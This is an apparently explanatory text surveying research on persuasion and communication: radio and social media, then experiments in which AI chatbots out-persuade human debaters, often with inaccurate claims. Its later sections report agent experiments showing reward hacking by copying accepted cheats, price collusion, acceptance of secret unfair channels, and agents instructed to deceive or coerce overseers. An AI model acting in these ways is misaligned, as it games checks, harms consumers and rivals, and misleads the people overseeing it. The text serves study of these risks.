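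Insurgents have disagreed about whom mobile phones help. Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security* reports that insurgents in Afghanistan and India made attacks on mobile networks a central part of their campaigns, while those in Iraq threatened phone companies that failed to keep the network running. If Shapiro and Weidmann are right, the Iraqi insurgents were protecting a network that did them more harm than good. They may have misjudged its effects, or valued it for something other than attacks.

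### Protest in Russia and censorship in China

Social media combine the reach of radio with the private exchanges of the telephone. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), the economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network, during the protests that followed the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. Cities where many people used VK may have differed from others in other ways too, so the economists looked for an element of chance in how the network spread. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, had attended university in St Petersburg, and his fellow students were among the first users and brought in friends from their home cities. VK therefore started spreading earlier in cities that happened to send students to the university in Durov's years than in cities that sent students a few years before or after.

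They found that 10% more VK use in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%, though only large cities showed this effect. They concluded that VK mainly made it easier to coordinate, rather than spreading criticism of the government. Greater use of VK increased support for the government, and protests were smaller or less likely where users were split between VK and Facebook. Critical news can spread through two networks as well as through one, but organising a crowd is easier when everyone uses the same network.

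Leopoldo Fergusson and Carlos Molina found a similar pattern across many countries, using the dates when Facebook became available in different languages. But expecting others to turn out can also make people less likely to join. Before a 2016 march in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their classmates planned to go. Students who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. They seem to have left the effort to others, which is the opposite of what happens in a stag hunt.

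China's censors behave as if they worry more about coordination than criticism. In a 2013 study, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could get to them, and later checked which ones had disappeared. They sorted the posts into 85 topics and compared the removed posts with the rest.

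Posts that attacked the government, its leaders or its policies, sometimes viciously, were no more likely to be removed than others. The censors concentrated on posts about events that had brought people together outside the government's control or might do so, and removed these posts whether they supported or opposed the government. A year later, King and his colleagues tested this more directly by submitting their own posts to sites across China and tracking which ones survived. The results were much the same.

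Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky challenged this finding in 2019, arguing that some of the apparent tolerance came from posts about policies on which the government had invited public comment. If so, uninvited criticism was tolerated less than the original study suggests. Censorship also reveals only what officials believe. They have strong reasons to judge the danger correctly, but they may remove posts about harmless gatherings out of caution, and nobody can observe the protests that would have happened without censorship.

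### How hard it is to change people's minds

Election campaigns spend heavily on persuasion, and researchers can test whether it works by randomly choosing which voters a campaign contacts. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 such experiments from American elections and added nine of their own. The campaigns used methods such as doorstep visits, phone calls and post. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero.

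They found exceptions. Contact long before election day could change minds, but the effect faded before people voted. Contact could also work when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care. In a later study of the 2020 presidential election, Broockman and Kalla found that messages about Joe Biden moved people more than messages about Donald Trump, whom voters already knew more about.

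The average effect of zero comes from experiments that measure what one more message adds when voters already know which party they prefer and hear from both sides every day. German radio listeners in March 1933 heard only one side, which may explain how radio won the Nazis three points in five weeks. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a persuader could do after silencing everybody else.

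The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason why persuasion often fails. He argues that if people believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and human communication would not have lasted. In his view, people therefore evolved to check messages against what they already believe and to judge whether the speaker is competent and means them well. They are hardest to persuade when believing a message would leave them worse off. Danning cites Mercier's review for the claim that propaganda is much less effective than policymakers have long presumed and mainly influences people already inclined to agree.

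The German results mostly fit this account, since Nazi propaganda failed among listeners who had little existing prejudice. But this kind of vigilance protects only the listener, not third parties. Hutu listeners could do what RTLM urged without acting against their own interests as they saw them. Refusing to take part could get a man killed as an accomplice of the enemy, while participants could loot their victims' homes. One killer told an interviewer that the work was more productive than raising crops, and that he and the others had taken so much sheet metal they could no longer count it.

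## Experiments in which AI systems try to persuade people

Political campaigns rarely change how people vote, but they also rarely get to talk with each voter for ten minutes, as a chatbot can. Researchers can measure how persuasive these conversations are by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a position or to one that doesn't.

Early language models were about as persuasive as ordinary people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared human persuaders with models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The average difference was g = 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero (g is nearly the same measure as the d used for experiments on cooperation). But the average combines very different tests, since GPT-3 wrote a single short message in these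 studies, while the newest models held conversations.

### More facts, fewer of them true

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with tens of thousands of British adults, who rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people about 8.3 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Some methods from research on human persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

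Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than one point. This is surprising given the theory of persuasion, in which the prosecutor fails if he misjudges what the judge needs to hear. The models may not have needed the information, because people reveal a good deal about their views as they talk. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, but they were also longer, so adapting to the listener may explain only part of the difference.

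Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text, mattered more than scale. It accounted for a 3.5-point difference between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about equal in size but released seven months apart. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add 3.2 points. They also had a second model predict which of at least 12 possible replies from a small, freely available model would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Developers who cannot afford the largest models can therefore still build persuasive AI.

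The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points and produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

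The false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than the true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones, which would explain the false claims. If he is right, a persuader can spread falsehoods without intending to deceive anyone, just by continuing to make claims.

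### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Several of the same researchers then tested AI against people who are unusually good at persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly assigned partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI.

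The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject and answered the same questions twice. Researchers call this an active control because the group does the same activities as the other participants, but without the persuasion. Subtracting the change in the control group's ratings removes the effect of those activities and leaves the effect of the persuasion.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
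|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people from an online survey panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
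| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after further training | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best performer in each group of human experts could win £1,000, and the debaters also earned a bonus that depended on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves, picking positions they expected to argue well, and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

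The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The last two rows of the table slightly understate how far the gap narrowed, because the 4.6 combines AI results from three experiments. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

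No human persuader in the first two experiments did as well as the AI. The researchers estimated that the best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, against the AI's 13.9. The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. It led by 6.0 points even over persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, so people's style of argument does not fully explain its lead.

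Some of the rules favoured the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text, but this also stopped them from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared. The human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A canvasser at work, by contrast, speaks to people face to face and might have a leaflet to hand over.

### Slowing the AI down

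The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. Multiplying these averages by the number of replies gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation from the AI, but fewer than 300 from a coached debater.

To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed some of the AI conversations to human speed. They had the program wait about 92 seconds before each reply, and they instructed the models to write messages as short as the debaters'. Models follow such instructions loosely, so the researchers changed the requested length each day to correct for earlier errors. For example, if the target was 51 words and messages in the first half of the conversations had averaged 60, they would have asked for 42 in the second half.

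With the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an uncertainty range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The same models did 4.2 points better without the limits.

This comes close to comparing two equally intelligent agents that differ only in how well they can communicate, because the fast and slow versions used the same models, with the same knowledge and the same goal. The 4.2 points cannot come from greater intelligence, so throughput is a source of persuasive power in its own right, and one that game theorists' models of persuasion leave out. This counts against the sceptic's idea that communication merely reveals how intelligent an agent is.

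However, the AI kept most of its effect when slowed down. It moved people by about 14 points at full speed, and so by roughly ten at the slower speed, which was as much as some of the world's best debaters managed after coaching. Before coaching, the debaters had trailed the full-speed AI by 6.0 points, so the slowed AI would have beaten the uncoached debaters by nearly two, although this estimate combines results from two experiments.

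Throughput also helps an agent less if its arguments are weak. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model made it about 1.8 points more persuasive. Small models can also write quickly, so speed does not explain their weaker results. Intelligence probably makes throughput more useful, because a more capable model can fill the extra words with better arguments.

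The test changed the length of the messages and the delay at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply may simply have annoyed people, who enjoyed the slow conversations less. But they didn't leave early, since the slow conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and the fast ones 6.5. Conversations with the coached debaters averaged 4.7, so the slowed AI still sent somewhat more text than the debaters did.

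The experiment measured throughput within a single conversation, so the 4.2 points do not include the advantage an AI system gets from being able to hold many conversations at once.

### What the extra words contain

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the extra words persuade people by providing more information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants rated the slow version nearly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect an advantage for AI over humans.

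Claims did not have to be true to persuade people, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Having more false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had made things up. This fits poorly with Mercier's view that people evolved to check what others tell them, at least for claims about public policy that few people can check during a chat. If the audience can't penalise falsehoods, accuracy depends on whoever builds or instructs the AI. Some models in these experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

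Evidence from other laboratories complicates this account. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven models either the same instruction to supply information or a plain instruction to persuade. In their second experiment, conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took the AI's side by 17.4 percentage points with the plain instruction and 20.3 with the information instruction. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the information instruction reduced the effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

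Chen and colleagues also rated the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with changes in opinion, while urging people to do something, such as phoning a politician, had the strongest. But a model may urge action mainly when the person already seems to agree, so this doesn't prove that the urging persuaded them.

Persuasion by AI can also do some good, as when it reduces belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning greatly weakened the effect. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about the AI's purpose, presented the exchange as a debate, replaced the conversation with a single message written for each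 person, or roughly halved the length of the replies.

That last result seems to conflict with the experiment on debaters, but slowing the AI in that experiment cut its messages by about four-fifths and added a long delay. Half of an AI's usual output may still be enough to give the best counterarguments to a particular conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues also had only 137 people in the short-reply version. They designed the experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction.

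The harm done by high throughput depends partly on the persuader's goal. An AI that can supply evidence against a conspiracy theory can also argue for one, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

### Donations, advertisements and votes

Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real British petitions. The conversations had sizable effects on behaviour, but these were uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes. Conversations that contained a lot of information, which work well for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

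The researchers who had tested the debaters therefore ran a fourth experiment with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked to a canvasser, talked to Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral conversation, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

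Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give, and those who gave donated larger amounts. This is stronger evidence than an opinion rating because participants had to give up money, though only a little. The experiment does not show that AI could raise large gifts or regular payments, and professional fundraisers may be much better in person than in a text chat.

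Advertisements are a more common form of political persuasion than long conversations. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 on average. For arguments against a higher minimum wage, they estimated that an advertisement would shift opinion by 5.9 points, based on an earlier study, and AI by 13.6.

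The typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and took more of the participant's attention than the video, so the comparison does not show that AI argues better minute for minute. A campaign might still prefer chatbots if it could get people to talk to them.

Opinions about candidates can be harder to change than opinions about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland, but moved American voters by less than four points out of 100. Science News and Waldron disagree about which American side moved further, but both report effects in this range. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate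 claims in all three countries.

People who come to feel warmer towards a candidate they oppose seldom go on to vote for that candidate. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 Americans said they had changed their voting intention after talking to a chatbot, compared with one in ten Canadians and Poles. Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for years, so they probably had less to learn about their candidates from a chatbot than Canadians and Poles did. The chatbots became much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts, but Chen and colleagues caution that forbidding facts may make a model worse at conversation in general.

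### From paid conversations to ordinary life

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a persuader, but most people would never start such a conversation on their own. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other common features, and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

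Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary version of the chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the hidden campaign about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

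In the hidden campaign, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money, and had added prompts about the economy when too few openings arose. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

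Even when the chatbot found an opening, the sentences that named basic income came to only about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. A chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous loses much of the throughput that makes it persuasive. This chatbot also didn't fully hide its purpose, since these users were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

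A company determined to persuade its users might change their opinions more than this. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, and their users knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive content. People may also trust a chatbot more after years of use than after four weeks. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, and opinions on a more familiar issue would probably have moved even less.

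The experiments also measured participants' views after they had heard only one side, whereas voters in a real campaign would hear replies from the other. If both sides used equally good chatbots, much of their effect might cancel out. If only one side had them, or the company that built them decided which positions they would argue for, listeners would be more like German radio audiences in March 1933.

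The effects of persuasion also fade over time. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the contests with debaters, laypeople and canvassers. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to give.

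A lasting effect of 1.9 points from one 14-minute conversation is still remarkable. Weekly conversations might have a larger effect, but none of these experiments tested that. An effect that fades would matter more for a decision made the same day, such as a donation, a bank transfer or a vote, than for public opinion over several years.

### Beating experts and persuading anyone

The AI led human persuaders by four to eight points, but it still failed to convert about half of the people who initially opposed the position it argued for, even though a panel of debaters had chosen positions that seemed easy to argue for. Among initial opponents, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting the position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

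The participants also had little reason to resist persuasion. They lost nothing by agreeing with a stranger about British policy, and the most anyone could lose in the donation experiment was a £1 bonus. These experiments therefore hardly test Mercier's claim that people resist messages that would leave them worse off.

Averages are a poor guide to some kinds of harm, however. The average shift in opinion is the right measure for elections, because a persuader has to move many people in the same direction to win one. But a fraudster can fail with 999 people and still profit from the thousandth, and an AI system that needs a guard to open a door can try each guard in turn. In such cases, the danger depends more on how persuadable the most persuadable people are, and on how many attempts the system gets before someone reports it. In these experiments, no one was asked to hand over their savings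 or break a rule at work.

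## Experiments in which AI agents communicate with one another

When AI agents communicate with each other, researchers can control almost everything that passes between them. They can delete one sentence, run the same model again and see what changes. These experiments are therefore a good test of whether a communication channel adds danger by itself, at least in simulated tasks.

### One cheat in a shared record

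The largest set of experiments concerns cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, as if it required 2 + 2 to equal 5, so every correct program failed it.

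The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore submitted correct code that failed, or reported the faulty test. A cheating agent might add a line that returned the wrong answer whenever that test's input came up. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

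When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Teammates communicated through this file rather than by conversation.

In the first round 33% of the agents cheated, although the record was still empty. A later experiment traced the gap between team agents and lone agents to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that the system would accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did. The first cheats therefore resulted from the experimenter's instructions and not from the influence of teammates.

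Once agents could read a record of their teammates' work, it affected whether they cheated. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its teammates to cheat, which would exaggerate this gap, so Vaid also planted records and changed one feature at a time. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

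A large team is likely to include at least one agent that cheats. For example, if each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them did.

An accepted cheat seems to influence other agents both by showing them that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, even though the code shown was identical. Catching a cheat is not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

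Actual conversation reduced cheating more than it spread it. In a version with a team chat and no labels, a message from the cheater recommending its approach made no difference, with 53 of 84 agents cheating with the message and 54 without it. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. But warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat. In a separate experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

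Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents kept silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, no agent copied the planted cheaters, so part of the gap between 44% and 2% may come from differences between the problems.

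Behavior also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

The cheats did little harm, and Vaid planted the first one in most of the experiments. But the experiments show that a developer who tests an agent alone can badly misjudge how it will behave in a team, because a few lines of another agent's work can change what it does even when its intelligence and instructions stay the same.

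### Conventions that nobody chose

A group of agents can also develop habits without a grader to approve them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), a program repeatedly pairs agents at random to play a naming game, in which each picks a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a group.

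Groups of 24 agents came to use a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, and so did groups of up to 200. The letter an agent picked was its only message. In a version with two letters, agents with no history chose each about equally often, yet groups settled on one more often than the other. As with cheating in teams, tests of single agents would not have revealed this preference.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to convert all the others. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Someone who controlled a few agents in a large system might therefore be able to change how all of them behave, though for some conventions even a majority would not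 be enough.

Critics argued that the models might have been repeating what they had read about such games in training, and that it was trivial for a model to keep picking a word that had worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that these criticisms overlook the groups' shared preferences and the tipping points. That is fair, but agreeing on a letter of the alphabet is still very different from agreeing on a convention that anyone cares about. The agents had no reason to prefer one letter to another, whereas an agent's instructions or training might discourage it from adopting a harmful convention.

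### Fixing prices with and without messages

Price-fixing has obvious victims, and researchers studying it have directly varied the agents' communication channel. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents built on GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not send messages, and nothing in their instructions suggested cooperating.

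Prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the instructions. Agents whose instructions repeatedly stressed profit earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents with the first set of instructions also stated this when asked, so the extra sentence seems to have drawn their attention to it rather than told them something new.

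The agents' notes to themselves help explain how they kept prices high without talking to one another. Some contained worries about starting a price war. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a price cut with a cut of their own, which faded over several periods. This resembles the threat that sustains collusion in the theory of repeated games, with prices as the agents' only means of communication. The result also held when different models competed and when the experiment used the much newer GPT-5.2.

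Silent collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two sellers built on a small DeepSeek model took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion, four took 542, and five never reached it within 1,000 rounds. Human sellers in the laboratory also found silent collusion harder in larger groups.

More capable agents may not have this difficulty. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents sold the same product. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still colluded, using a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Banning the private messages would therefore not have stopped the collusion, and it would have removed the evidence of the agreement.

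Messages made more difference in an auction. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers. Each lot was worth $80 to sellers and $100 to buyers, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In most versions, each seller could send one message a round to all the other sellers. Some sellers also got a warning from their chief executive that they would be "decommissioned" if they failed to keep up their margins. Others learned that a regulator was reading their messages.

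| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and a regulator | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, regulator and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk to one another coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but earned less in total, probably because they held out for prices that buyers refused. The difference in profit may be due to chance, since each condition had ten sessions and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The regulator lowered prices when the sellers were under no other pressure, but made almost no difference once the chief executive had threatened them. What an agent's superiors demand may matter more than whether it can talk to other agents.

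Removing the sellers' communication channel later did not help buyers. In a small follow-up, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) let sellers in the same kind of market talk for 20 rounds under pressure, then erased their memories and chat. The sellers read the old price in the public trade record and matched it for the remaining ten rounds. High prices had also persisted among human sellers after conversation ended. However, each seller could trade only one lot a round and there were as many buyers as sellers, so nobody could gain by undercutting. A price would be harder to maintain this way in a market where a cheaper seller can take the others' customers.

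### Offering rivals a secret channel

The experimenters decided who could talk in these markets, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let the agents decide. They offered players in two four-player games a private channel to one partner and told them explicitly that it was secret and unfair to the others. Players could refuse without penalty, but ten of the twelve models accepted every time. The models accepted a second offer, of secret strategic hints for the pair, almost as often.

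Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the channel, and their refusals depended on how the offer was worded. When the offer still described the channel as private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair, Qwen accepted 58% of the time and Claude 100%. Raising ethical concerns cut acceptance to 3% or less among the larger models. Anyone who wanted agents to collude would presumably choose the neutral wording.

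An offer also led to an alliance only if the chosen partner agreed. GPT-4.1 always accepted the channel, but it often chose Claude, which refused, so only 30% of its offers led to an alliance. A few agents that refuse to collude can therefore prevent some collusion among the rest.

Zeng and Rudzicz then watched four small models use the channel. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, players lay cards face down and make a claim about them, which the next player may challenge. Partners told each other what cards they held in about 80% of their messages and promised not to challenge each other in 74%. In most cases they didn't bluff much more than before, but they challenged far less, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32.

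Equality of scores, where 1 means that all players score equally, was 0.74 without a secret tool, 0.69 with the shared hints and 0.60 with the private channel. The hints already told partners not to challenge each other, so the ability to talk seems to have had an effect beyond that of a shared plan. Only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) played these games, so the size of the advantage for leading models is unknown.

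### Agents instructed to influence others

Agents that work for different people may try to influence each other. Smith and colleagues built five test environments. In three of them, a privacy review, a code review and a review of research methods, one agent needs another's approval. In the other two, agents of equal standing negotiate a meeting time or share a forum while doing research. One agent had instructions to influence the other by persuasion, deception or coercion, except in the research setting, which tested only persuasion.

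Deception swayed overseers the most and coercion the least. In the scheduling negotiation, agents told to bargain fairly got their preferred time in 2.7% of runs. Agents told to deceive got it in 69.7% of runs, and 13.4% of their negotiations ended without a meeting. Agents told to coerce got it in 53.5%, but up to 44.7% of their negotiations ended without a meeting. Agents told to persuade got it in 36.3%, and 34.9% of their negotiations ended without a meeting, often because they turned down a compromise.

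An agent can easily recognise a threat and walk away from it, but a lie about the facts gives it no such warning.

In the research setting, an agent with a hidden aim tried to redirect a colleague's work on AI safety. On average, persuasion raised the share of colleagues that changed direction by 21 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade a copy of itself, the increase was more than 62 points. Several other models had little or no detectable effect.

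These agents deceived and threatened because researchers had told them to. The results are therefore a good measure of what a malicious user could get the models to do, but a poor measure of how often agents would deceive or threaten unprompted. Even when instructed to, the Claude models almost never made threats. Smith and colleagues also did not control for whether the models recognised the situation as a test, which could make them behave better or worse than in real use.

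The pricing and cheating experiments come closer to unprompted behaviour. Fish and colleagues never mentioned collusion to their agents, and Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat. But researchers had still designed the settings to reward misbehaviour. Such simulations can show that a communication channel is enough to produce a harm, and which sentence or label triggers it. They don't measure how many deployed agents will face such a situation, and guessing is risky because the models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

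### When talking doesn't help

In much ordinary work, agents have communicated too poorly for communication to make them more dangerous or more useful. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two compatible features to add to the same piece of software, usually requiring changes to overlapping code. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features.

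A message channel did not significantly improve this, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps using it. It did reduce clashes between their edits. The agents could agree on who would change which lines, but in one case they never discussed what values their code should use, and the combined program failed. In a review of 50 failures, the most common cause was that an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner would not carry it out. The next most common was that an agent did not do what it had promised. In a smaller test, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

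Better-organised communication can fix some of these problems. *Relic* (2026) reports that two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of 47 task pairs under its system for organising agents, compared with 13 under the standard arrangement. A single agent completed 26. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for robots, agents that could talk to each other succeeded 39.6% of the time and those that could not succeeded 36.7% of the time, while a central planner that saw everything reached 48.0%.

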